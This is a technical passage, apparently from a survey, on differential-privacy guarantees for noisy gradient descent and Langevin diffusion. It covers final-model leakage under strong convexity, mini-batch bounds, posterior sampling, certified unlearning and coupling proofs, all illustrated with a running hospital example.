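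|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |

Full fine-tuning was best without noise, slightly better than the two-phase method at a noise scale of 0.1, and worst by a wide margin at the highest noise level. The two-phase method was best at 0.3. The contrast was even larger for a small vision transformer with better features on another dataset. Without noise, training the head alone and training the whole network gave results within half a percentage point of each other, but at a noise scale of 5, training the head alone reached 93.2% and training the whole network reached 53.9%.

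The experiments support the theory more strongly than the proofs in the 2024 version do. Those proofs compare two upper bounds on the loss, which cannot show that one method beats the other, and they assume the noise stays below a certain level. The 2025 version adds approximate lower bounds for two-layer ReLU networks. The Langevin model, at least in the 2024 version, leaves out clipping, which the experiments use.

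Poor tuning may also account for some of the damage, since Ke and colleagues tried only three learning rates. *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?* measured how well each layer's features separated the classes in vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on part of CIFAR-10. Noise degraded the features badly when the hyperparameters were poorly chosen, but had little effect after careful tuning, even with strong privacy. So a random head can distort pretrained features, but it is uncertain how much this harms a well-tuned model.

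### How wide a private network should be

Comparing widths at a fixed (ε, δ) budget is more practical than comparing KL bounds, because clipping keeps the guarantee the same and only accuracy varies. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports such a test for networks that learn the functions on their connections instead of using fixed ones such as ReLU. Without noise, accuracy on synthetic data rose quickly up to a width of about 24 and then stayed roughly flat. At ε = 2, test accuracy rose with width up to about 64 and with training steps up to about 64, and fell when either was larger. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best width was only about 8.

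At least for these small networks, extra width therefore did little harm unless training was private. The results for the pretrained ResNet-50 and the vision transformers suggest that a large network can still do well under noise if its features are already good and the hospital trains only a few of its parameters.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) bound the loss of DP-SGD on new data, as well as on the training records, for networks with many layers trained from scratch. Their result requires the dataset and the width to be large enough and relies on the theory of linearised networks. It therefore does not cover the regime where features change substantially during training, in which Ye and colleagues saw the effect of depth reverse.

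## Leakage from the final model under strongly convex loss

The path bound grows in proportion to training time for any model. It can greatly overstate the leakage to the insurer, who sees only the published parameters. When the loss is strongly convex, curving upward in every direction, leakage from the final model levels off, so the hospital can train for as long as it likes without the leakage growing indefinitely.

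### An exact example

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the average of some measurements on its n patients, and finds it by noisy training with the loss ½‖θ − x‖² for each record x. The gradient of the average loss is θ − x̄, where x̄ is the mean of the records. Replacing one record by another at distance Δ moves x̄ by Δ/n. The two gradients therefore differ by Δ/n at every θ, and the path identity gives

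KL(paths) = Δ²T/(4σ²n²).

To find the KL divergence between the final models, start both runs from the same fixed point. The gradient pulls θ towards x̄ at a rate equal to its distance from x̄, so a displacement at time s has shrunk by a factor e^(−(T−s)) by time T. In a short interval ds, the replaced record pushes the two runs a further (Δ/n)ds apart. Adding up what remains of these pushes puts the final means

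(Δ/n) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−(T−s)) ds = (Δ/n)(1 − e^(−T))

apart. The noise shrinks in the same way. An interval ds adds a variance of 2σ²ds, of which a fraction e^(−2(T−s)) remains at the end, so the final variance in each direction is σ²(1 − e^(−2T)). Both distributions are Gaussian, and the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

KL(final models) = (Δ²/(2σ²n²)) · (1 − e^(−T))/(1 + e^(−T)) = (Δ²/(2σ²n²)) tanh(T/2).

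For small T, tanh(T/2) is close to T/2, so the final model leaks at the same rate as the path. As T grows, tanh(T/2) approaches 1, and the final model's leakage levels off at the path's leakage after two units of training time. In the running example, with Δ = 4, the path KL after 1,000 steps is 0.008 nats and the final-model KL is 0.0008, so nine tenths of the path's leakage is evidence that only the earlier parameters contain.

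A strongly convex loss pulls θ towards the minimum, which shrinks the effects of both the record and the noise from early steps. The published θ therefore mostly reflects the last unit or two of training time. With a linear loss, these early effects don't shrink, and the KL divergence grows for as long as training continues.

Starting from a random θ₀ instead of a fixed one leaks less about the record early in training. If θ₀ has variance σ² in each direction, which is the diffusion's stationary variance, the variance stays constant and the KL divergence is (Δ²/(2σ²n²))(1 − e^(−T))². This grows as T² at first and approaches the same limit as with a fixed start.

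### The general argument

For any quadratic loss, the gradients are linear in θ, so the parameters stay Gaussian and we can calculate their final distribution in the same way. For most other losses, the final distribution has no exact formula. Chourasia and colleagues showed that the leakage still levels off if the distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality throughout training. They used Rényi divergences, but the argument is shorter for KL divergence.

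Let g be the difference between the gradients on D and D′, and F = log(p/p′) the privacy loss at time t. With equal noise in every direction, the equation that the Fokker-Planck equations gave for KL in the section on anisotropic noise becomes

d/dt KL(p‖p′) = −σ² E‖∇F‖² − E[g · ∇F].

Young's inequality limits the cross term. For any γ between 0 and 1,

−g · ∇F ≤ ‖g‖²/(4γσ²) + γσ²‖∇F‖².

Since g is never longer than S/n,

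d/dt KL ≤ S²/(4γσ²n²) − (1 − γ)σ² E‖∇F‖².

Setting γ = 1 throws away the negative term and gives the path bound again. A smaller γ keeps some of it, at the price of a larger first term. But E‖∇F‖² depends on two unknown densities, so one needs a lower bound on it, and the log-Sobolev inequality supplies one. If p′ satisfies it with constant c, then E‖∇F‖² is at least 2c times the KL divergence, and

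d/dt KL ≤ S²/(4γσ²n²) − 2(1 − γ)cσ² KL.

New leakage arrives at a constant rate, and existing leakage decays in proportion to its size. With γ = ½ and no leakage at the start, the solution is

KL(final models) ≤ (S²/(2cσ⁴n²)) (1 − e^(−cσ²T)).

In the mean-estimation example, the variance never exceeds σ², so c = 1/σ² and the bound is (S²/(2σ²n²))(1 − e^(−T)). The exact value is this bound divided by 1 + e^(−T), so the bound is about twice the exact value when T is small and approaches it as T grows.

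Fixing γ causes the early factor of two. If γ can change during training, the best γ is 1 until the bound reaches a quarter of its final value, and then falls gradually towards ½. The resulting bound follows the path bound at first and then levels off at the same value as before. Values of γ below ½ never help, although Chourasia and colleagues suggest using a γ near zero late in training. The first term grows without limit as γ approaches zero.

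### From diffusion to gradient steps

The argument still needs a value for c, and it has to cover training in discrete steps. Suppose each record's loss is λ-strongly convex and β-smooth, so that its curvature lies between λ and β in every direction. A gradient step with η < 1/β then brings any two parameter vectors closer together, by a factor of 1 − ηλ or better. A map that shrinks distances by a factor r turns a log-Sobolev constant c into c/r² or more, and adding Gaussian noise of variance v raises 1/c by at most v. After each step, therefore,

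1/c(new) ≤ (1 − ηλ)²/c(old) + 2ησ².

Chourasia and colleagues draw the initial parameters from a Gaussian with variance 2σ²/λ, which gives c = λ/(2σ²), and check that c never falls below this value.

A construction called tracing diffusions extends the argument to discrete steps. The gradient on D equals the average of the gradients on D and D′ plus half the difference between them. The average is the same function of θ for both datasets, so each step can begin by applying it in a single jump, which cannot increase the divergence. The half-difference and the noise then enter gradually over a time η, with the half-difference held at its value from the start of the step. At the end of that time, the parameters have exactly the distribution that noisy gradient descent gives. The two drifts stay within S/n of each other, so the differential inequality holds inside every step. If training also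 projects θ onto a convex set after each step, the projection is the same for both datasets, so it cannot increase the divergence either.

The construction involves no approximation, so the step size η only has to be below 1/β. Earlier proofs that relied on the limiting distribution needed far smaller steps, and the number of gradient computations grew with the number of parameters.

For Rényi divergence, the log-Sobolev inequality is applied to p′ reweighted by (p/p′)^α. This produces an extra negative term, which contains the derivative of the divergence with respect to α. Dropping the term would be valid, but the final level would then grow as α². Chourasia and colleagues keep it and solve the resulting partial differential inequality, which gives

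R_α(final models) ≤ (αS²/(λσ²n²)) (1 − e^(−ληK/2))

after K steps. The theorem requires a λ-strongly convex and β-smooth loss with gradient sensitivity S/n, a step size below 1/β, and the Gaussian start described above.

A fixed starting point allows a larger constant c. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) iterates the recursion for c from such a start, where c is infinite. The paper's formula implies that c never falls below λ(2 − ηλ)/(2σ²), almost twice the value above. With this value of c, the general bound levels off at slightly more than half its earlier limit.

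### How close the bound is

The table gives Rényi divergences of order 10 for the running example with λ = 1. "Composition" means the path bound, and the last column gives the exact divergence for estimating a mean from a fixed start.

| Steps | Composition | Final-model bound | Exact, mean estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0037 |
| 160 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.0073 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.0079 |
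| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.0079 |

Composition gives the tighter bound for about the first 160 steps. In general, the two bounds cross at about step 3.2/(ηλ). The crossing point does not depend on the order α, because both bounds are proportional to α, contrary to Chourasia and colleagues' remark that the crossing comes earlier at higher orders.

At order 1 the bound levels off at 0.0016 nats. This limits the insurer's membership advantage to 0.028 and gives an ε of about 0.27 at δ = 10⁻⁵, for any number of steps. The path bound gave an ε of 0.61 after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after 100,000.

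These figures depend heavily on λ. With λ = 0.001, the final-model bound would level off at 1.6 nats, and the curves would cross only after about 160,000 steps. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² makes any convex loss strongly convex, but a λ small enough not to affect the model's accuracy may be too small to help with privacy.

Chourasia and colleagues also prove that no bound of this kind can be much smaller. They take mean estimation with one record that differs and all others at zero, and show that the Rényi divergence is at least

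(αS²/(4σ²n²)) (1 − e^(−ηK)).

In the limit, this lower bound is a quarter of the paper's upper bound. A factor of about two comes from simplifying the exact value to get the lower bound. The exact value in the table is half the upper bound, and the improved c closes nearly all of that remaining gap, giving 0.0081 in the limit against an exact 0.0079. The formula is therefore close to the best possible for strongly convex losses as a class, though a particular loss may leak less.

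### Accuracy at a fixed privacy budget

Because the leakage levels off, the hospital can choose the noise once and then train until the model is good enough. If every gradient is at most G long, setting σ² = 4αG²/(λrn²) keeps the Rényi divergence of order α below r for any number of steps. Chourasia and colleagues bound the expected excess loss after K steps by

(2βG²/λ²) e^(−ληK) + 2βdσ²/λ,

where d is the number of parameters. The first term measures how far training still has to go, and the second is the cost of the noise. They set η = λ/(2β²) and stop after (2β²/λ²) log(rn²/(αd)) steps, when the two terms are of similar size. In terms of ε and δ, the excess loss is then of order

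βdG² log(1/δ)/(λ²ε²n²).

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 that every (ε, δ)-private method has an excess loss of order at least d/(ε²n²) on some dataset, so the result is optimal up to a factor of log(1/δ) and the constants that describe the loss. Each step computes n gradients, and the full run computes on the order of n log n. The noisy stochastic method they analysed needs n² gradients and has an error larger by a factor of log² n.

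Hiding the path improves this result only modestly. At the recommended stopping time, the composition bound is larger than the final-model bound by a factor of roughly ¼ log(rn²/(αd)). With the running example's noise, a budget of r = 0.016 at order 10 and 10 parameters, the factor is about two. With 1,000 parameters, the two bounds nearly coincide. A full-batch method that converges this fast stops before the composition bound grows much larger than the final-model bound. Hiding the path matters more when training must last many times 1/λ, as Ye and Shokri's title suggests.

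The number of steps can also be prohibitive. Ryffel and colleagues measured values of β/λ between 55,000 and 260,000 for logistic regression on image features. At the lower value, the factor 2β²/λ² in the step count is about six billion. They improved the analysis to allow η = 1/(2β), which reduces this factor to 2β/λ, or 110,000.

### Mini-batches

The simplest way to handle random mini-batches of b records is to treat each batch as a small dataset, which replaces n² with b² in the bound. With batches of 50 in the running example, the KL bound then levels off at 16 nats instead of 0.0016. But most batches don't contain the patient's record.

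Ye and Shokri obtain a much better bound by treating the two kinds of step differently. A step whose batch contains the record adds at most ηS²/(4σ²b²) to the KL divergence, by composition. In any other step, both runs apply the same gradient map and then add noise. Adding Gaussian noise is a diffusion with no drift, so the general argument applies without the cross term, and the KL divergence can only fall. If the map shrinks distances by a factor r, the step divides the KL divergence by at least

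1 + 2cησ²/r².

This is exact for Gaussian distributions with equal variance. The noise in the steps without the patient's record therefore helps hide what the earlier steps revealed.

A patient's protection then depends on when training last used their record. Suppose the hospital divides its 5,000 records into 100 batches of 50 and uses them in the same order in every pass. For a patient in the first batch, the KL bound levels off at about 0.0006 nats, because 99 steps on other batches follow before the model is published. For a patient in the last batch, it is about 0.08 nats, because the model is published without any further steps.

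Shuffling the records once before training hides each patient's position. The KL bound is then the average over positions, about 0.0037 nats, however many passes the hospital makes. By contrast, the path bound with secret batches was 0.009 after 1,000 steps and would reach 0.9 after 100,000.

However, the average hides the greater leakage for patients in the last batch. Only one patient in a hundred is in that batch, but high-order Rényi divergences give these cases most of the weight. At δ = 10⁻⁵, Ye and Shokri's bound gives an ε of about 1.6 in this example. For the whole path, with batches drawn afresh at every step, Bok's accountant gave an ε of about 0.52 after 1,000 steps and 6.7 after 100,000. For small δ, the final-model analysis therefore improves on composition only in long runs.

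Ye and Shokri also cover batches drawn afresh at every step, but less successfully. Their bound levels off at about 0.02 nats in the same example. At order 1, it amounts to assuming the attacker knows which batches contained the record, so it misses most of the benefit of keeping this secret. They note that the bound could be improved.

All these bounds level off because the loss is strongly convex. If the loss is only convex and smooth, the gradient map may not shrink distances, and c falls steadily as noise accumulates. A record used once, in the j-th step from the end, then leaks 1/j of what it would leak in the last step. This decay helps in a single pass, but over many passes Ye and Shokri's bound grows without limit. Coupling proofs avoid this growth when the parameters stay in a bounded set.

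### A mini-batch bound that fails

Ryffel and colleagues derived a simpler result for batches drawn afresh at every step. Their bound is the full-batch one, with n² in the denominator and no dependence on the batch size:

R_α ≤ (4αG²/(λσ²n²)) (1 − e^(−ληK/2)).

Ye and Shokri found an error in Ryffel and colleagues' proof. For any fixed sequence of batches, the distribution of the parameters satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with the constant the proof uses. But for an attacker who doesn't know the sequence, the distribution is a mixture over all possible sequences, and a mixture can have a much smaller constant than any of its components.

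Mean estimation in one dimension, with the running example's n, η and σ and batches of one record, shows that the bound itself is wrong at high orders. All records are 0 except one, which is 2 under D and −2 under D′. Keeping θ between −2 and 2 makes G = 4. After one step, the formula gives 0.0013 at order 20. But with probability 1 in 5,000, the step uses the record that differs and moves θ by 0.04, more than the standard deviation of θ at that point (0.028). This possibility alone makes the true divergence at order 20 greater than 11.

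The error also affects their experiments. They took image networks pretrained on public data and retrained only the last layer on private data, which is logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, at a nominal ε of 1, their method reached 70.3% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for DP-SGD and 70.7% without noise. But they used the faulty bound to set their method's noise level, so the 2.3-point gain over DP-SGD was not measured at equal privacy.

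In a second comparison, which does not depend on the bound, training an additional block of the network raised accuracy to 77.0% without noise, but accuracy with DP-SGD stayed at 67.8%. Restricting training to a convex problem therefore did not lower DP-SGD's accuracy in this experiment.

Even logistic regression needs adjustments to meet the theory's conditions. Ye and Shokri add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to make the loss strongly convex and limit the length of the feature vectors to make it smooth. They clip each record's gradient before adding the penalty's gradient, so that clipping doesn't weaken the penalty.

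They state that the clipped gradient still behaves like that of a strongly convex loss. This is true for two classes, where the gradient always points along the same line and clipping changes only its size. With three or more classes, the clipped gradient can change direction as θ changes, and if λ is small, a step can move two parameter vectors farther apart. The proof of the privacy bound would need another argument for that case.

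### Least squares in high dimensions

The bounds so far use only the weakest curvature λ and the largest possible gradient. In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) try to calculate the leakage itself for linear regression with a quadratic penalty. They assume that the numbers of records and parameters are large and similar. Training goes through the data once, one record at a time, without clipping.

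Noisy training can be approximated by a diffusion whose noise has two parts, the noise added deliberately and a Gaussian approximation of the randomness from sampling records. The parameters at time t are then approximately Gaussian, with a computable mean and covariance. The patient's record is used in a single step. The two runs have the same distribution before that step and follow the same equation after it, so the difference between them can only shrink. In a direction where the loss has curvature a, the difference between the means shrinks as e^(−au), where u is the step size times the number of steps since the record was used. The record's effect therefore fades quickly in directions where the data vary a lot, and slowly in directions where only the penalty provides curvature. A bound based on λ assumes the slowest rate in every direction.

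Because each run uses the record only once, at a random position, Lin and colleagues average the exponentiated Rényi divergence over positions, much as Ye and Shokri do. In simulations with 1,500 records and 1,000 parameters, the leakage rose, then levelled off. They also trained with clipping thresholds of 3, 5 and 7 and computed Ye and Shokri's bound for those runs. When prediction error was similar, that bound was higher than Lin and colleagues' own estimate for training without clipping.

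The comparison is between a guarantee and an approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the diffusion and the real algorithm have nearly the same prediction error in high dimensions. Simulations support the conjecture that their full distributions also agree, but this is unproven. Similar prediction error is weak evidence that the Rényi divergences are close, because a Rényi divergence depends on rare outputs. To save computation, Lin and colleagues also searched for the worst case only among pairs of records in the simulated data, using a rule of thumb to pick the most revealing ones. A new patient could be more unusual than any of them, and without clipping, that patient's gradient has no upper limit.

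The sampling noise in their diffusion is also questionable because it assumes the other patients' records are random draws, whereas the attacker in differential privacy knows those records and is unsure only of their order. The difference matters little in these simulations, where the added noise is more than ten times as strong as the sampling noise. With less added noise, the calculation could overstate the protection against an attacker who knows the other records.

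## Leakage once training has converged

On a strongly convex loss, Langevin diffusion settles into a distribution with a known formula,

π_D(θ) = exp(−L_D(θ)/σ²) / Z_D,

where Z_D is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. This is the Gibbs distribution. To check that the diffusion leaves it unchanged, write the Fokker-Planck equation as ∂p/∂t = ∇·( p(∇L_D + σ²∇log p) ). The inner bracket is zero when ∇log p = −∇L_D/σ², which is true of π_D.

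The Gibbs distribution is a Bayesian posterior with an added temperature. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of a record and any penalty on θ represents the prior, Bayes' rule gives a posterior density proportional to exp(−nL_D). The Gibbs distribution divides that exponent by nσ², which acts as the temperature. At temperature 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and higher temperatures flatten it. In the running example, nσ² = 2, so each patient's record counts half as much as in the ordinary posterior.

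In differential privacy, drawing from a density proportional to exp(−βL_D) is called the exponential mechanism. Here β = 1/σ². *Privacy for Free* (2015) showed that, under standard assumptions, the randomness of a posterior draw already provides some differential privacy.

### Two guarantees

Let h(θ) = (L_D′(θ) − L_D(θ))/σ². The privacy loss of a draw from π_D is

log( π_D(θ)/π_D′(θ) ) = h(θ) + log( Z_D′/Z_D ).

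Suppose that replacing one record changes the average loss by at most B/n at every θ. Then h is at most B/(nσ²). The integrands of Z_D and Z_D′ differ by a factor of at most e^(B/(nσ²)), so the second term has the same limit, and

privacy loss ≤ 2B/(nσ²) for every output.

This is differential privacy with δ = 0. For B = 1, the running example gives ε = 1. The argument does not require convexity or a limit on the number of parameters, but training can take extremely long to reach the Gibbs distribution if the loss is not convex. A bounded loss has no Gibbs distribution on an unbounded parameter space, because the density would not decay toward zero. The hospital therefore has to confine θ to a bounded region or add a penalty. The penalty cancels from h because it is the same for both datasets.

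Many losses are unbounded. In logistic regression, flipping the label of a patient with features z changes the loss by |θ·z|, which grows with θ, but the gradient changes by at most the length of z. The log-Sobolev inequality can use this. If L_D′ is λ-strongly convex, π_D′ satisfies the inequality with c = λ/σ². The gradient of the privacy loss is the gradient of h, whose length is at most S/(nσ²), so

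KL(π_D‖π_D′) ≤ (σ²/(2λ)) · S²/(n²σ⁴) = S²/(2λσ²n²).

With λ = 1 and S = 4, the bound for the running example is 0.0008 nats, which is the exact value for mean estimation. The privacy loss is concentrated around its mean, so the Rényi divergence of order α is at most α times this bound. This gives ε of about 0.19 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Minami and colleagues proved the KL bound in other symbols, with the prior supplying all the curvature. For logistic regression with feature vectors no longer than r and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², they allow each record's log-likelihood a weight of up to

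β = (ε/(2r)) √( nλ/(1 + 2 log(1/δ)) ).

With 5,000 patients, r = 1, λ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this weight is 0.72, not far from that of an ordinary posterior. However, their model has an intercept, which means a record's gradient can be as long as √(r² + 1), so the weight should be 0.51.

### One draw from a posterior

An ordinary posterior has a temperature of 1, so σ² = 1/n and the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If the prior is Gaussian with variance τ² and no record's gradient is longer than G, the KL bound is 2G²τ², which does not depend on n. For G = 1 and τ = 1, the bound is 2 nats for any number of patients, which hardly limits an attacker. A prior with τ = 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.02 nats. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* explains why more data may not help. In logistic regression, the likelihood can be almost flat for some datasets and parameters, so only the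 prior guarantees any curvature.

The paper starts from an exact formula. The ratio Z_D′/Z_D is the average of e^(−h) under π_D, so

R_α(π_D‖π_D′) = log E[e^(−h)] + (1/(α − 1)) log E[e^((α−1)h)],

with both averages under π_D. Any limit on how widely h varies turns this into a bound. If h stays within an interval of length w, the privacy loss never exceeds w, but the divergence at a finite order is smaller. For w = 1, as in the bounded-loss example, it is at most 0.24 at order 2. As α tends to 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives a KL divergence of at most w²/8, or 0.125 nats. If h has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance s², the bound is αs²/2.

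Leakage also depends on how the record changes. In logistic regression, replacing only a patient's label leaks at most a quarter of the bound for replacing the whole record. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, adding or removing a record changes the posterior's width as well as its centre, and the Rényi divergence in one direction is infinite above a certain order. If the features have length at most R and the measurement noise has variance v, the paper guarantees a finite value only below order 1 + v/(τ²R²). When v = τ²R², this limits the order to below 2, so converting to an (ε, δ) guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵ gives an ε above 11.5.

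The leakage above is for a single draw. Releasing 100 independent draws, as a Bayesian might do to show uncertainty, leaks 100 times as much in KL divergence.

### Approximate samplers

For most models, nobody can draw exactly from the Gibbs distribution π_D. *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) warns that an approximate sampler may not be as private as an exact one. Suppose a sampler outputs the whole dataset with probability γ and otherwise draws exactly from π_D. Its output distribution is within γ of π_D in total variation, but it sometimes reveals every training example.

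If the exact draw is (ε, δ)-private and the sampler is within γ of it for every dataset, the probability of any set of outputs under D exceeds its exact value by at most γ. The same error under D′ gets multiplied by e^ε. The sampler is therefore

(ε, δ + (1 + e^ε)γ)-private.

Minami and colleagues combine this with a convergence theorem for noisy gradient descent. γ must be below 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to add no more than 10⁻⁵ to δ at ε = 1, and the number of steps grows as 1/γ². For ten parameters and a largest curvature ten times the smallest, their formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, each with n gradient computations.

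Ganesh and Talwar (2020), in *Faster Differentially Private Samplers via Rényi Divergence Analysis of Discretized Langevin MCMC*, avoid this by bounding the sampler's error in Rényi divergence. They compare noisy gradient descent with the diffusion it approximates, on the same dataset. Descent keeps using the gradient from the start of each step, whereas the diffusion's gradient changes as θ moves. If θ moves at most r within a step and the loss is β-smooth, the two gradients differ by at most βr. The path bound then applies with βr in place of S/n:

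R_α ≤ αβ²r²T/(4σ²).

A typical r is proportional to √η, so the error shrinks in proportion to η as the steps get smaller. Brownian motion occasionally moves much further, and most of the proof deals with these rare large moves.

For strongly convex and smooth losses, this lowers the number of steps from order d³/δ² to order d/ε⁴, where d is the number of parameters, ignoring logarithms and curvature. A very small δ therefore no longer requires many more steps, but halving ε multiplies the steps by 16. The number of steps also grows with the fourth power of the ratio of largest to smallest curvature, compared with the square in Minami and colleagues' result.

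More steps alone don't remove the error, because noisy gradient descent with a fixed step size converges to a slightly different distribution. For mean estimation, the limiting distribution has variance σ²/(1 − η/2) in each direction, about 1% more than the Gibbs distribution at η = 0.02. This bias makes the Rényi divergence from the Gibbs distribution infinite at orders of 2/η = 100 and above. It doesn't harm privacy, though, because the limiting distributions under D and D′ have the same variance, and the KL divergence between them is 1% lower than between the two Gibbs distributions.

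A proof that goes through the Gibbs distribution therefore requires sampling accuracy that may not be necessary for privacy. Chourasia and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing the two training runs directly. A hospital that wants a faithful posterior, for example to report uncertainty, still needs accurate sampling.

### A general private optimiser

*Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* argues that one diffusion can replace the various private optimisation methods. For a convex loss, a draw from the Gibbs distribution has an expected excess loss of at most dσ², so the hospital should use the least noise that the privacy guarantee allows. If the loss is bounded and δ = 0, this minimum is σ² = 2B/(nε), and the expected excess loss is at most 2dB/(nε). If the loss is strongly convex and δ is positive, σ² can be of order 1/(ε²n²),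 and the excess loss on the training data matches the best known rates up to logarithmic factors.

The paper improves on earlier results for loss on new data when δ = 0. For convex losses, the excess loss is of order d/(εn) + 1/√n, without the logarithmic factors of the previous bound, so it matches the best non-private rate as ε grows. The paper also proves that for some non-convex losses, no private method can do better than order d/(εn), up to logarithms, even when δ is positive.

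The (ε, δ) guarantee comes from the path bound, so it also holds if the diffusion stops early. Under strong convexity the diffusion comes close to the Gibbs distribution after a time of order 1/λ, times a logarithm. The path bound at time T is λT/2 times the Gibbs bound, so at that point it is larger only by a logarithmic factor. (At T = 20 in the running example, the factor is 10.)

The same method can sample from a Rashomon set, which contains all models whose loss is within ψ of the best. A hospital could use several such models to see whether equally good ones disagree about a patient. Flattening the loss inside the set makes the density uniform there, but near the edge the gradient can be nonzero under D and zero under D′. The resulting sensitivity is of order √(βψ) for a β-smooth loss, so it adds little only if ψ is of order 1/n² or smaller.

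This universality applies more to the guarantees than to the computation. The number of iterations grows linearly with d when the steps are discrete, but it does not grow with d for DP-SGD with standard settings.

### Reweighting as well as moving

The Langevin sampler in that paper would have to run forever to keep δ = 0. *On the Stability of Spherical Hellinger-Kantorovich Flows* (Mustafi and Mukherjee, 2026) studies a variant that gives a pure guarantee after a finite time. Besides moving parameters as Langevin diffusion does, the variant reweights them, lowering the probability where it is above that of the Gibbs distribution and raising it where it is below.

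Let R₀ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of log(p₀/π_D), where p₀ is the starting density, and R₀′ the same for D′. The reweighting shrinks these differences at least as fast as e^(−t), where t is time in the paper's units. In the notation used here, the bound for every θ is

|log( p(θ)/p′(θ) )| ≤ 2B/(nσ²) + e^(−t)(R₀ + R₀′).

The bound does not require convexity or a log-Sobolev inequality, but the parameter space must be compact and have no boundary (a torus, for example), and the losses must be smooth. With a uniform start and an average loss between 0 and 1, R₀ + R₀′ can be 5,000 in the running example. After 13 units of time, the second term is only 0.011. The bound is very loose at the start, because both runs begin from the same distribution and the true privacy loss is zero.

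A second theorem also assumes that the two Gibbs distributions satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, and it bounds the KL divergence. With the best choice of its free constant, the bound converges to the value that the log-Sobolev argument gives for the Gibbs distributions themselves. Mustafi and Mukherjee derive a simplified formula from this bound, but it is much weaker because its limit is larger by a factor exponential in the starting difference.

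Both theorems describe exact solutions of the equation. The reweighting depends on the current density, which a computer can only approximate, so an implementation again has to account for sampler error.

### Deleting a record

Suppose a patient withdraws consent after the hospital has trained its model to convergence on D. The hospital replaces the record, giving D′, and continues training. The parameters start from π_D and move towards π_D′. Both the current distribution p and the target π_D′ now follow the same diffusion, so the term in the KL equation that came from different gradients vanishes:

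d/dt KL(p‖π_D′) = −σ² E‖∇log(p/π_D′)‖² ≤ −2λ KL(p‖π_D′).

The inequality uses c = λ/σ² again. Together with the bound on the starting gap, it gives

KL(p‖π_D′) ≤ e^(−2λt) S²/(2λσ²n²).

The table compares this with retraining from scratch for mean estimation. Retraining starts at a distance of 1 from the new minimum, with the Gibbs variance. Both columns use the continuous-time formula.

| Steps after the request | KL to the new limit, continued training | KL to the new limit, retraining |
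|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 0.000015 | 23 |
| 250 | 0.00000004 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.000003 |

Continued training reaches any given KL about 357 steps sooner than retraining does. Its starting KL is of order 1/n², but because convergence is exponential, its lead in steps grows only with the logarithm of n. With a large enough dataset, the starting KL may be acceptable before the hospital takes any steps.

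In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) turn this into a deletion method with a certified guarantee. They want nobody to be able to reliably tell the updated model from one retrained on D′, so they bound the Rényi divergence in both directions. They use noisy gradient descent with the parameters kept inside a ball, and prove that the algorithm then has a unique limiting distribution for any continuous gradient. They measure the gap to that limit instead of to the Gibbs distribution, which avoids the bias from a finite step size.

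The bound on the divergence of order α shrinks more slowly as α grows, at about 1/α of the KL rate for strongly convex losses. In mean estimation, the divergence shrinks at the full KL rate for every order, so the bound is pessimistic there. Deleting k records at once multiplies the starting bound by k². Handling deletion requests one after another is harder, because each guarantee relies on the previous one at twice the order. After 20 requests, the calculation involves orders more than half a million times as high as the one the hospital wants.

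Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, using handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST and pretrained features of CIFAR-10 images. Deleting one record took a single step for ε between 0.1 and 5, with accuracy similar to retraining. For 100 records and ε = 1, deleting 20 at a time took 40% fewer steps than an earlier method by Neel and colleagues, but deleting 5 at a time could take more steps than that method. Deleting all 100 at once took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining.

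The comparison with retraining depends on the setup. The number of steps was fixed at 10,000 to ensure convergence from a starting distribution deliberately centred far away, and a shorter run might have been enough. The experiments also use δ = 1/n, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee than is standard.

The theorem also covers non-convex losses, but the rate it guarantees for them is exponentially small. For a ball of radius 1 and the running example's step size and noise, the general limit on the inverse log-Sobolev constant contains e raised to a power above 250,000. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose for practical use.

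Deletion also does not undo an earlier release. If the insurer kept a copy of the old model, that copy still leaks as much about the patient as it did before the request.

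## Bounds from coupling two training runs

The log-Sobolev argument shows that leakage from the final model levels off when the loss is strongly convex. Coupling proofs construct the training runs on the two neighbouring datasets jointly, with shared noise, and track the distance between them. They show that leakage also levels off for convex losses that are not strongly convex, and for some non-convex losses, provided that the parameters stay in a bounded set.

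### Two starting points, the same noisy steps

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, started from a simpler problem. Two runs begin a distance Δ apart and take the same k steps. Each step applies a map to the parameters and adds Gaussian noise with variance v² in every direction. The attacker sees only the end of one run and has to say where it began. If none of the maps can move two points further apart, then

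R_α(endpoints) ≤ αΔ²/(2kv²).

The paper's informal statement omits the square on the distance. If the maps are the identity, the endpoints are Gaussians with variance kv² and means Δ apart, and the bound is exact. By the theorem, no other choice of maps is worse.

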